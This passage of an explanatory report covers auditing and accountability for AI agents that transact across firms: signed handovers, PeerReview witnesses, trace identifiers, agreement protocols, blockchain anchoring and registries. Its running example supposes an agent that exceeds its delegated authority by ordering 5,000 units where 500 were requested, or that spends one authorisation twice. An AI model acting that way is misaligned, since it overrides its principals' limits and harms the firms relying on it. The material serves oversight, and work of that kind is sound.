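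The relation gives only a *partial order*, meaning that some pairs of events are left unordered. Suppose A sends B a cancellation at about the moment C ships the goods. No chain of messages links the two events in either direction, so Lamport calls them concurrent. Unless the clocks are accurate enough, nobody can tell from the logs which came first, and a contract between the firms would have to cover such cases, for example by making a cancellation effective only once C has acknowledged it.

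To apply the second rule, an investigator has to know which entries in A's and B's logs correspond. The firms can show this by including a reference to the earlier message in each new one. If B's order contains the hash of A's request, B must have written the order after the request existed, since nobody could have guessed the hash beforehand. A timestamp is much weaker evidence, because B can record whatever time it likes.

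### Signed handovers

References put the messages in order, but the firms may still disagree about what the messages contained. They can settle this if the sender and receiver both sign each handover. A signs its request for 500 units, and B returns a signed receipt that includes the request's hash. B then signs its order to C, and C returns a signed receipt. Each firm stores the signatures it receives.

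If B's agent changed the quantity, the firms now hold the following evidence:

| Firm | Signed evidence from another firm |
|---|---|
| A | B's receipt for a request for 500 units |
| B | A's request for 500 units, and C's receipt for an order for 5,000 |
| C | B's order for 5,000 units |

A's receipt, signed by B, proves that 500 went into B, and C's order, also signed by B, proves that 5,000 came out, so the quantity changed at B. The investigator can establish this without B's log, so it doesn't matter whether an employee of B has since edited that log. B could still claim that somebody stole its signing key.

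The same evidence can clear B. If B ordered 500 and C's agent misread the number, C has no order for 5,000 signed by B, and B has C's receipt for 500. If B's agent sent an order for 500, got no reply and tried again with 5,000, C can produce the second order even if B's software never logged it. Signed handovers can therefore reveal missing entries as well as altered ones, provided someone received the message and kept it.

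Signed handovers don't explain why the quantity changed. B's agent may have misunderstood the request, or an employee may have overridden it. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, discusses "he-said-she-said situations", where two computers accuse each other of having failed. Signatures can resolve many of these, and the researchers' later system, PeerReview, builds on signed handovers. But the cause of the changed quantity lies inside one firm, where there is no second party to sign anything.

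### If B keeps back its receipt

Suppose A sends its signed request and B never returns a receipt. B can prove that A asked for 500 units at 12 euros, but A can't prove that B received the request. B can then fill the order at a profit if the market price falls, or say that the request never arrived if the price rises.

A could insist on getting B's signature first, but then B would be exposed. Cryptographers call this the problem of *fair exchange*, in which either both parties should get what they were promised or neither should. Even and Yacobi showed in 1980 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this for signatures on a contract without a third party, and Pagnia and Gärtner proved a more general version in 1999. It is impossible because messages arrive one at a time, so at some point one party has a usable signature and the other doesn't, and the party that has it can stop there.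 The parties can reduce this advantage by releasing their signatures a few bits at a time, but whoever is ahead when the exchange stops still has a small advantage.

A third party that handled every message would solve the problem, but it would bring back much of what makes a central log hard to accept. *Optimistic* protocols, which Asokan, Schunter and Waidner developed in the late 1990s, need the third party only if something goes wrong. In a version that Silvio Micali published in 2003, A and B choose a third party, T, and then take three steps:

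1. A sends B the request, encrypted so that B can't read it without help from A or T.
2. B signs a receipt for the encrypted request and returns it.
3. A sends B the request in readable form.

If B refuses to sign, it never learns what A wanted, and A can go to another broker. If A disappears after the second step, B takes the encrypted request and its own receipt to T. T decrypts the request for B and forwards the receipt to A, so both get what they were due. If A and B are honest and their connection works, T never learns of the order. A second layer of encryption that only B can remove prevents T from reading the request even in a dispute.

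A and B still have to trust T a little, because T could unlock the request for B and withhold the receipt from A. But only A and B need to agree on T. B and C can choose someone else, perhaps in another country, so nobody needs authority over all three firms. Optimistic protocols therefore suit open settings, though the extra steps are probably justified only for orders large enough to be worth disputing.

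### PeerReview

Signed handovers show what B received and sent. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) also checks whether a participant sent the right response to what it received. The system is designed for networks run by several organisations that may not trust one another.

Each computer in the network, or *node*, keeps its own log of the messages it sends and receives. The log is a hash chain, and each entry also has a sequence number and a type, such as "send" or "receive".

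Before sending C an order, B logs it, signs the log entry's sequence number and hash, and attaches the signature to the message. Haeberlen and colleagues call the signed pair an *authenticator*. It commits B to the new entry and every earlier entry in B's log. C checks the signature, logs the order as received and returns an authenticator from its own log. Neither can add an entry for a message the other never sent, because an entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator.

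Every node has a set of witnesses, which do much more than the witnesses that countersign a log's summaries. C forwards B's authenticators to B's witnesses, which regularly ask B for the part of its log between the oldest and newest authenticators. If B kept one log for A and another for C, no single chain could contain all the authenticators, and the witnesses would have proof that B had cheated.

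The witnesses then replay the log. Each has a copy of the reference implementation, the software that B is supposed to run. A witness starts it from a saved state, feeds in the messages B received and compares its output with the messages B sent. If the software responds to a request for 500 with an order for 500, but B's log has an order for 5,000, B has broken the protocol. The witness can pass the evidence to any other node, which can repeat the check without trusting the witness.

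### What PeerReview guarantees

PeerReview treats bad answers and silence differently. A node is *exposed* when another node has proof of its misbehaviour. A node that fails to acknowledge a message or hand over part of its log is only *suspected*, because a slow connection would look the same. If B doesn't acknowledge A's request, A sends the request to B's witnesses, who pass it on to B and suspect B until it answers. Other nodes can refuse to deal with B until then, which gives B a reason to acknowledge the request. The exchange still isn't fair, since B may already have read the request.

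Haeberlen and colleagues tried this with a simulated video network in which 100 clients were supposed to forward the video to one another. One client forwarded data only when witnesses challenged it. It still received most of the video in time, but it had to send more data than if it had cooperated. When the client refused to forward anything, the others stopped sending to it.

The system has two main guarantees. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest node, directly or through other messages, every honest node will eventually expose or permanently suspect either that node or an accomplice. In addition, no honest node will ever expose or permanently suspect another honest node. The first guarantee sets no deadline, so B's order for 5,000 units might ship before anyone replays the log. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that accountability is not enough where a fault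 does serious and irreversible damage, such as a cash machine paying out money.

These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The software is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Messages between honest nodes get through if the sender retries often enough.
- Each node has a signing key tied to a lasting identity, so that B can't return under a new name after its exposure.
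- The witnesses have the reference implementation.
- Either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is honest.

PeerReview also can't check whether information from outside the network is true. In Haeberlen and colleagues' example, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, if an employee of B typed "5,000" into its ordering system, a replay would treat the number as a legitimate input and the order would pass.

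One PeerReview experiment resembles the position of A and C, who may never be in contact. In an email service that stored messages on its users' computers, one user stored an item and went offline. When another user asked for it, the three faulty nodes that held the copies replied that it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed all three after their first false reply, although the two users were never online at the same time.

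### What PeerReview costs

On 2007 hardware, signing and checking added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request and its reply, a delay that matters between machines in one room but hardly at all over the internet. Replay slowed the servers more. When four file servers acted as witnesses for one another, with two witnesses each, every server did its own work and repeated that of two others, so its capacity fell to about a third. For short bursts of requests, capacity recovered almost fully when the witnesses put off their checks until a quieter time. In the email service, five witnesses per node raised average network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second.

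The number of witnesses per node largely determines the overhead. Suppose a network has 1,000 nodes and up to 10% may be dishonest. To be certain that every node has an honest witness, each needs 100. If each has six witnesses chosen at random, the chance that all six are dishonest is about one in a million for any one node, and about one in a thousand that this happens to at least one node in the network. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore suggest accepting a small risk of missing misbehaviour, which would let the system grow from hundreds of nodes to far more. In an open setting, though, the 10% limit on dishonest nodes would be a guess.

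Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle for firms like B. In an earlier paper, *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that organisations in one network may be competitors and reluctant to share information. Because PeerReview lets any node audit another's past and current states, they advise leaving sensitive information out of the part of the system it checks. A broker's sensitive information is its orders, so following this advice would leave little to check. B could more easily accept an accountancy firm than a rival broker as a witness.

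Witnesses also need a reason to do the work, because a witness that skips its replays saves money and loses nothing itself. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) addresses the problem of selfish participants. Firms that already pay for audits might pay their witnesses too.

### Why replay fails for a hosted language model

B's agent runs on a language model, which violates PeerReview's first assumption. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung note in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. A witness could therefore give the model A's request and get an order for 500, even if the model had really given B's agent an order for 5,000.

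Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. PeerReview handles ordinary randomness of this kind by logging the seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers, so that a witness can reproduce them.

But a hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier may not disclose the seed or allow the customer to set it. Even a fixed seed may not be enough, because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order of the additions can depend on how many other customers' requests the supplier is processing at the same time. A tiny difference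 occasionally changes which word the model chooses, and everything after that word may differ. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time a witness tries to replay the log.

A more practical approach is to log the model's reply as an external input, like the weather report, and replay only the ordinary software around it. If the model replied "order 500" and the software sent an order for 5,000, the replay would show that the software introduced the error. If the model replied "order 5,000", the replay would show that the software processed the reply correctly, which at least traces the fault to the reply. But B could invent the reply, so it would be much better evidence if the supplier signed it.

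Witnesses can also check the messages against rules without examining how the agent arrived at them. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest replacing replay with a check against a formal specification where one exists. For example, a rule that an order's quantity must equal the quantity in the request it refers to would catch the order for 5,000. Such checks would not catch a poor choice that broke no rule, such as ordering from an unreliable supplier when a better one had the same price.

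If the witness can use the same version of the model, it can run the request many times. If the model answers "500" in all 1,000 attempts, B's claim that it answered "5,000" looks doubtful. But a rare error is still possible, so this is only statistical evidence, much weaker than the proof that replay gives for deterministic software.

### An identifier that travels with the request

All these checks depend on finding the relevant entries. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to rely on stolen credentials that happened to appear in both companies' records. In an Internet-Draft of May 2026, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose putting an identifier in every request for this purpose. Users, agents and the services they call would each record their own part, and the identifier would link the records.

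The draft has four types of record, which would look something like this for A's order:

| Type | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | A manager at A tells its agent to buy 500 units |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | A's agent authorises B's agent to buy up to 500 units |
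| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The authority expires at midnight |
| Action | A call to a service or tool, recorded where it took effect | C's system receives B's order |

Each record has a *trace identifier*, which stays the same for the whole job, and a *parent identifier*, which points to the event that led to the recorded one. An investigator can use the trace identifier to collect all the records of A's order, then use the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree. The tree follows the happened-before relation without depending on clocks. Many companies already trace requests through their own systems in a similar way. Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend this to cover identity, delegation and changes in authority.

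Recording authority also helps. If A's delegation record limits B to 500 units, an order for 5,000 is evidence that B exceeded its authority, not just that the numbers differ. But the sample action records in the draft and in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* have no field for quantity, although these samples are only placeholders.

The September version replaces the May text. Kühlewind and Birkholz dropped "AI" from the title and now present the design as suitable for any complex chain of delegated work. They also added an example very similar to that of A, B and C. A user asks their agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and can't tell which of the three agents is at fault.

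The September version also lets each agent send its records directly to the other agent's store, over the connection they are already using. C would then have a copy of B's record of the order, so B couldn't change that record unnoticed. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this requires more trust in the operators than an independent store would. They also allow for attestation and for registering important records with a transparency log such as SCITT.

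The proposal has no official backing yet. Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on starting a working group, but the IETF's record of the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists it as declined on 6 July 2026.

### When somebody drops the identifier

Suppose B's software doesn't pass A's trace identifier on to C. An investigator who searches for that identifier will find A's and B's records but none of C's. C's records will have a new identifier or no identifier, as though the job had started with B. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design has no central component to repair the break, since the links depend on every participant using the identifiers consistently. They also say it can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

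B may have dropped the identifier by accident. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal builds largely on OAuth, a standard way of giving software limited access to an account. In a reply on an IETF mailing list, Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses something else, such as a cookie or a fixed API key. Many older systems use such methods, so some of the first breaks in the chain would probably occur there.

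B may also have a good reason to withhold the trace identifier and the list of earlier participants. They would tell C that B was acting for A, and C might then approach A directly. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore let a firm replace the list with a meaningless code at its boundary and keep the key. An investigator can reconnect the records if B produces the key. If B refuses or has lost it, the result is the same as if B had dropped the list.

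C can reduce the risk by rejecting orders that carry no identifier, but B could still attach the identifier of a different job, and C couldn't tell. A signed order that contains the hash of A's signed request is harder to fake, and an investigator who has both messages can match them without any identifier. Firms would still benefit from including identifiers alongside hashes, because identifiers are easy to search for.

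### Rules that each party can check from its own history

The computer scientists Munindar Singh and Amit Chopra study protocols that each party can follow using only its *local history*, meaning the messages it has sent and received. In the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which Singh published in 2011, a protocol specifies what information each message contains and whether the sender must already know it, instead of prescribing a sequence of steps.

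For the order, the protocol could have two messages:

| Message | Job number | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Request, from A to B | out | out |
| Order, from B to C | in | in |

"Out" means that the sender sets the value, which it may do only if it doesn't already have one for that job. "In" means that the sender must already have the value in its history and must use it unchanged. A may therefore choose the quantity, but B can't send the order until it has received A's request, and must copy the 500. Software at B could check this before each message leaves, without consulting A, C or any central body.

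An investigator can use the same definition afterwards to find violations. Each job can have only one quantity, so if A's history has 500 for job 7 and C's has 5,000, somebody broke the protocol. If the messages are signed, the investigator can see that it was B. The protocol also gives witnesses the rule they need when they can't replay a language model. A designer can check in advance that the protocol never leaves two parties free to set the same value.

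It is difficult to decide how strict the protocol should be. Brokers often combine several customers' requests into one large order. To allow this, the protocol would have to let B set the quantity of its order to C, and then an order for 5,000 would no longer break a rule by itself. A more elaborate protocol could make B list the requests that the order covers, so that anyone with the list could add them up. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language would be even harder to fit into such a scheme, though they could use a strict protocol only for the final order.

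### How often two sides' records agree

European derivatives trading shows how well two-sided records work at scale. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), both parties to a derivative must generally report it within one business day to a trade repository, a company that collects such reports for regulators. About 184,000 parties reported 13.8 billion events in 2025, according to ESMA's slides on its annual data report. The repositories *pair* the two reports of each trade, then *match* them by comparing their contents.

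FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* gives what was thought to be the first official matching rate since the rules took effect in 2014. The two sides' reports matched for only 40% of swaps, a common type of derivative, though some in the market had feared a lower rate.

More recent ESMA figures show that in mid-2024, shortly after new reporting rules came in, about 30% of records of open trades had no corresponding report from the other side. By the end of 2025, the share had fallen to between 10% and 12%. ESMA credits much of the improvement to a common format for all reports. Paired reports may still disagree about the price or amount, so the share of trades with some discrepancy is probably higher. For securities loans, which fall under separate rules, ESMA's slides show that mismatches in loan and collateral details remain high.

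Some mismatches have mundane causes. In share trading, ESMA found that some firms' software removed the zeros at the start of a trade's identification code while the other side kept them, so computers could no longer match the two reports. The same could easily happen to an identifier for agents' requests. ESMA also found cases where the two sides reported different quantities for the same trade. Most of these cases came from two countries, which suggests a difference in local reporting practice more than dishonesty.

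A mismatch between two firms' reports doesn't show which firm is wrong. ESMA says it can't assign such errors to one party in advance, so regulators often have to contact both firms, sometimes in different countries. Each firm sends its own report, which doesn't have to include the other firm's signature. Signed handovers would let a regulator settle many of these cases from the reports alone.

Following up on mismatches seems to work. In one exercise, 18 national regulators contacted 86 firms about 228 problems with their EMIR reports. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half for 149 of the problems (65%). Fines probably contributed little, since regulators imposed only two penalties or other formal measures for EMIR reporting breaches in 2024.

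Agents from different firms have no legal duty to report and no regulator following up with them, so their records might agree less often than those of derivatives firms. But the agents' software could create both records at the moment of the handover, while derivatives firms often assemble their reports afterwards from several internal systems. Nobody has comparable figures for agents yet.

Keeping two sets of records is also expensive. ESMA lists two-sided reporting and reconciling the reports among the main costs of its rules. But A&O Shearman's *ESMA final report on the simplification of financial transaction reporting* explains that ESMA's final report of July 2026 does not recommend switching completely to one-sided reporting, because regulators use the second report to judge the quality of the first. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* describes an exception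 that ESMA does propose. When a financial firm trades with a non-financial one, the financial firm would report for both. Nobody would have to reconcile the two sides, which would spare smaller firms a good deal of work. But if C let B report for both of them in the same way, the only record of the order for 5,000 units would be B's.

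## When does a shared ledger add anything?

If A, B and C kept one log together, they would have no mismatched records to reconcile afterwards, and no single firm would hold the only copy. But signatures and witnesses can already expose a firm that edits its log or shows people different versions of it, and they are much simpler to run than a shared ledger. The ledger is worth the extra trouble only if the firms need a single order of entries that everyone accepts as entries are added and no one member can dictate.

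### Spending the same authority twice

Suppose A gives B's agent a signed authorisation to spend 6,000 euros on one purchase. B's agent presents it to C and, a second later, to another supplier, E. A's signature is valid both times. Neither supplier knows about the other, so both ship, and A gets two bills. If C and E keep separate logs, comparing them would reveal the duplicate, but only after the goods had shipped.

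On a shared ledger, each supplier would wait for its claim on the authority to be recorded before it shipped anything. The ledger would order the two claims, and the members' software would accept the first and reject the second. It hardly matters which supplier comes first, as long as everyone agrees on the order before anyone acts on it.

A ledger could also settle what happens when A's cancellation crosses with C's shipment and no chain of messages shows which came first. The contract could say that whichever is recorded on the ledger first counts. That may not be the order in which the two events happened, but both firms would know which one counted.

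The sequence of events also matters when a key is stolen. If B cancels a key, A and C need to know whether a signed order came before or after the cancellation, and B has a motive to backdate the cancellation. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design that uses a permissioned ledger, which only approved members can join, mainly to hold agents' public keys and a register of cancelled credentials. The credentials themselves stay with their holders.

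The dispute over the 500 units is different because B's order to C doesn't compete with A's request to B, and both can be in the record at once. The firms disagree about who said what to whom, and anyone can settle that by reading their signed messages in any order. A ledger would give each firm a copy of the messages, but if C's agent misread 500 as 5,000 and logged the wrong figure, the ledger would preserve the mistake.

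Even double spending doesn't always require a shared ledger. C and E could ask A's bank whether anyone had already used the authority, much as a shop checks a card payment. The bank then decides which use came first. A ledger becomes useful if the suppliers can't agree on a bank, or fear that the bank would favour A.

### How the members agree

Many agreement protocols follow a pattern that Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999. One member, the leader, proposes the next batch of entries. The others check it and vote in two rounds. The first round stops members from approving two different batches for the same place in the ledger, and the second makes sure a decision survives a change of leader. If the leader stalls or sends different batches to different members, the others replace it.

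A leader can still put its own entries at the front of a batch, or leave out a rival's entry until another member takes over as leader. The protocol guarantees that all members have the same order, but not that the order is fair.

### Why three firms are too few

Suppose a ledger has *n* members, and up to *f* of them may be faulty in any way at all, including lying. Faulty members may never reply, so the others must be able to decide with *n* − *f* votes. The rule for witnesses applies here too, with votes in place of signatures. Two conflicting batches can't both pass if 2*k* > *n* + *f*, where *k* is the number of votes needed. Putting in *k* = *n* − *f* gives

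2(*n* − *f*) > *n* + *f*, or equivalently *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

The bound applies under *partial synchrony*, meaning that messages will eventually start arriving within some time limit, but nobody knows when. This describes the internet reasonably well. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved in 1988 that no protocol can do better under this assumption, even if the members sign everything.

For A, B and C, *n* is 3, so *f* has to be 0. If two votes are enough, B can approve an order for 500 with A and an order for 5,000 with C while the connection between A and C is slow. Requiring all three votes prevents this, but lets B halt the ledger by refusing to vote. To tolerate one faulty member, the firms need a fourth member, perhaps A's bank or an accountancy firm. With four members and three votes required, any two groups of three share at least two members, and at most one of those is faulty.

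| Members | Faulty members tolerated | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 |

If the firms trust one another not to lie and worry only about crashes, 2*f* + 1 members are enough to tolerate *f* crashed members, so three firms can tolerate one crash without adding a fourth. Some ledger software protects only against crashes by default, so a firm that distrusts its partners should check which kind of fault the software handles.

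Like witnesses, the members have to be independent of one another. If anyone could join, B could join under ten names. A permissioned ledger prevents this by checking who its members are. Public blockchains instead weight each participant by its computing power or by the money it has deposited, so ten names give B no more influence than one.

### Three ways to use a ledger

The firms could run a permissioned ledger themselves or write their entries to a public blockchain such as Ethereum. They could also keep separate logs and use a public blockchain only for anchoring, which means periodically recording a summary hash on it.

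| | Permissioned ledger | Public blockchain | Anchoring on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Approved members | Anyone who pays the fee | Each log-keeper writes its own log and publishes the hashes |
| Who can block an entry | The leader, for a short time; any *f* + 1 members, for as long as they like | Whoever assembles the next blocks, usually for a short time | The log-keeper, by leaving the entry out or not publishing a hash |
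| Delay | Usually seconds or less | Seconds to get into a block, and often minutes to become final | None for the entry, but the log-keeper can still change it until the next hash |
| Cost | The members' computers and staff, and the work of agreeing on rules | A fee for every entry, which rises with demand | A fee for every hash, however many entries it covers |
| What it exposes | Entries to the other members, unless they hide them | Entries to everyone, permanently | The hash, the time and the account that published it |

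Anchoring does roughly what a witness does. It wouldn't stop B's agent from spending the authority twice, because the blockchain orders only the hashes and nobody checks the entries behind them for conflicts. The other two can stop it, but with some loss of confidentiality. On a permissioned ledger, B's competitors might be members, and B would have to hide its prices from them while giving their software enough information to check its entries.

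### Do the parties need one?

Wüst and Gervais (2017), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, offer a decision procedure that many people still start from. Gerard (2018), in an article also titled *Do you need a Blockchain?*, writes out their flowchart as a series of questions:

1. Do you need to store data about the current state of a process?
2. Is there more than one writer?
3. Can you use a trusted third party that is always online?
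4. Are all the writers known?
5. Are all the writers trusted?
6. Does the public need to be able to verify the record?

The parties don't need a blockchain if they answer "no" to either of the first two questions or "yes" to the third. Otherwise, the choice depends on the writers. If some writers are unknown, the parties may need a public blockchain. If all the writers are known and trusted, the parties don't need one. If the writers are known but not trusted, the parties may need a permissioned blockchain, and the answer to the last question determines whether the public should be able to read it.

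A, B and C have a record to store and three writers. If they can agree on D or a bank as the third party, the procedure ends at the third question. It would also end there for a single company and for the firms that report to the US Consolidated Audit Trail. Only parties with no acceptable third party continue past that question, and these are mostly competing firms and agents in open settings.

Gerard, a critic of blockchains, finds most of this plausible but thinks Wüst and Gervais are too optimistic about where blockchains fit. For logging, the procedure lacks a question about whether entries can conflict. If A, B and C trusted no common body, it would lead them to a permissioned blockchain, although signed messages would settle their dispute about the 500 units. It would be better to ask first whether two entries could each be valid alone but not together. If they couldn't, the firms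 can skip the other questions and use signed handovers and witnesses.

The third question also leaves no room for partial trust. As a central log-keeper, D could read, withhold and alter entries. A transparency service that stores only hashes, and has witnesses watching it, can do much less harm, so firms that would never accept D as log-keeper might well accept such a service.

### What anchoring costs and what it catches

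Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that logs each step an agent takes, including the action the model proposed, any approval, and the result. It groups the entries into batches of, for example, 100 and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the recorder publishes

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

on a public blockchain. Each published hash covers the one before it, so an operator that deletes a whole batch leaves a visible gap. The blockchain stores 32 bytes for the hash and a pointer to the previous one, but none of the entries. Recording an event takes about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, which is negligible next to the time a language model needs.

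For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the recorder publishes 1,000 hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that this would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, or $2.30 on a *layer-2 network*, a cheaper system that bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum. Larger batches cost less, but an intruder could change more entries before the next hash is published. At one event a second, batches of 1,000 would cost 23 cents on the layer-2 network and leave up to 17 minutes of entries exposed. Batches of ten would cost about $23 and leave up to ten seconds of entries exposed.

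The Ethereum figure may be far too high for 2026, because it assumes fees of almost $7 per hash. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent registries, found that posting a rating to Ethereum cost a median of 5.5 cents between late January and mid-May. At that price, 1,000 hashes would cost about $55. The comparison is rough, because a rating and a hash are different transactions, but it suggests that cost is rarely a good reason to avoid anchoring.

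Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed them at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. With the Merkle batches added, edits and deletions were detected at all ten positions. Only the version with anchoring could detect a second, conflicting copy of the log.

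The experiment is weaker evidence about disputes between firms. The dispute between two organisations was simulated, and the events were synthetic except for 38 from real coding agents, which the researchers used to check speed. The researchers made both copies of the log themselves and compared the second with hashes they had published for the first. Anchoring was the only one of the five set-ups that let a neutral outsider check the record, but the researchers didn't test any alternative to a blockchain, such as a witness or a transparency log.

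The paper recommends anchoring to a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral body beforehand, as with B's agent and a supplier it found that morning. For two firms that have already agreed on an auditor, it says a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler.

Even those parties have to agree on which blockchain account belongs to B's recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to a separate channel, such as a signed notice from B. B could name one account to A and another to C, then anchor a different log under each. Both logs would pass every check until A and C compared account names. B also still has to hand over the entry itself.

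### A ledger in the path of every task

Other designs make the ledger part of the agents' work. In *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents register their identities on a blockchain and record a hash of each task's data there. *Smart contracts*, programs that run on the blockchain, control who may use which resource and when a task may move to its next stage. Participants jointly sign each move, so if what they signed included the quantity, B and C would have to agree on 500 or 5,000 before the order could go ahead.

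Zou and colleagues found that recording a task or issuing a permission on the blockchain took between 26.5 and 64 milliseconds. They conclude that the delay is acceptable because a language model takes seconds to respond. But they ran everything on one server with a local test blockchain, averaged ten runs and left out network delays. No separate organisations had to reach agreement, and none tried to cheat. The figures therefore leave out most of the time that an agreement protocol would take between real firms, and don't show whether the protocol would still work if one firm were dishonest.

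Zou and colleagues also argue, one by one, that the design can counter ten kinds of attack, but they don't report success rates from actual attacks. Some of the arguments are weaker than they look. For instance, the system tries to detect malicious instructions by comparing each incoming prompt with a hash on the blockchain. A mismatch would show that somebody changed the prompt on the way, but a prompt that was already malicious when its sender registered it would match.

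A year later the same research group dropped the requirement for a ledger. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that blockchain delays and fees, and the need for all participants to share one ledger, had limited where BlockA2A could be used. In the new design, each agent keeps a hash chain signed with a key that the core of its operating system protects. This is much easier to deploy between strangers, but it moves the trust to the operator's own machine, which has to stop the key from signing two versions of the log. The paper proposes a framework without performance measurements, so it doesn't yet show that the replacement works better.

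*AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, makes a similar objection to identifiers that depend on a blockchain. Looking them up can be slow or fail, which is awkward for agents that delegate work many times a minute. It adds that an identifier can prove control of a key, but a stranger still needs an outside reason to trust whoever holds it.

### A public ledger that anyone can write to

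The largest trial so far of a public ledger for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Its three registries do not record agents' individual actions. An identity registry gives each agent a token that links to a description of its services. A reputation registry stores ratings from anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators. The third registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the main networks by 13 May. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits this registry for much the same reason.

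By that date the registries on three blockchains had 173,473 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one declared service. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) identifies two ways people inflate the numbers. Some register what is really one agent from many accounts, apparently to collect free tokens, and others register many agents from one account. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), summing up another study, calls early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

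The ratings are worse because 98.7% to 100% of them, depending on the blockchain, had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so nothing showed that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. On Base, a rating cost about a quarter of a cent to post. One perfect rating was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The identity token can also be transferred, so B could presumably buy one that came with good ratings.

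Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated because they had received their first funds from the same account as other reviewers. This rule may catch some unrelated people whose first funds came from the same place. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. The study did not measure whether anybody lost money by relying on these ratings.

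The ledger worked as intended. Everyone saw the same ratings, and reviewers could mark a rating as withdrawn but not delete it. Outsiders could also download the whole record and check it for manipulation without asking permission, which would have been much harder on a private platform. But the software could not distinguish real customers from invented ones, and writing to the ledger was so cheap that ratings from invented customers came to dominate. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a settled payment or a verified task. A receipt signed by both sides would serve the same purpose, and the firms could exchange it without a ledger.

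### Two projects that closed, and others that lasted

None of these agent systems has had years of use by competing firms. Two large industry projects came closer, but both ended in November 2022.

In 2018, IBM and the shipping line Maersk launched TradeLens, a permissioned ledger for shipping documents and container movements. Several of the largest rival lines joined, and some agreed to run computers that helped approve entries. When the two companies announced its closure, Maersk said that the platform was viable but that the industry had not collaborated widely enough to make it financially worthwhile. Maersk had a reason to blame low take-up rather than its own product, but some rivals had indeed objected early on to a platform that a competitor owned. The ledger gave rivals copies of the record, but its agreement protocol could not give them control of the business.

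In 2017 the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) chose shared-ledger technology to replace the system that settles share trades. It stopped the project five years later and wrote off about 250 million Australian dollars. A review by Accenture found serious problems with the design and its ability to meet the exchange's requirements. It also criticised how ASX and its supplier managed the work, so management was partly to blame for the failure. Participation was not the obstacle, since brokers would have had to use whatever system ASX installed. ASX later chose a conventional product.

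Wüst and Gervais's third question would have counted against the ASX project from the start, because ASX was already a central body that every broker used and regulators supervised. A ledger could still have given brokers faster access to shared data, but they didn't need an agreement protocol for that.

Some shared-ledger consortia have lasted longer. Italian banks began using a permissioned ledger in 2020 to reconcile the accounts they hold with one another, and around 100 banks had joined by the end of that year. Their trade association led the project, so no bank had to join a competitor's system. Each bank sees only the transactions it is party to. In shipping, the Global Shipping Business Network, a non-profit owned jointly by several shipping lines and port operators, kept operating after TradeLens closed.

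These cases are good evidence that shared ownership and a narrow purpose help a consortium survive, but weaker evidence that it needs a ledger. When two Italian banks compare their records of the same payment, they mostly need to establish who sent what to whom, and signed messages in a common format could also show that. Their association could instead have run a central database, since the banks already trusted it to set the rules.

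## How can a party prove part of its record without revealing the rest?

To settle the dispute over the 500 units, C may need to prove only one number, the quantity in the order it received. If C proves this by handing over its log, it also reveals everything else its agent recorded. Several cryptographic methods let C show one field of one entry and keep the rest hidden, though they also make it easier for C to disclose only what helps its case.

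### Why handing over the whole log does harm

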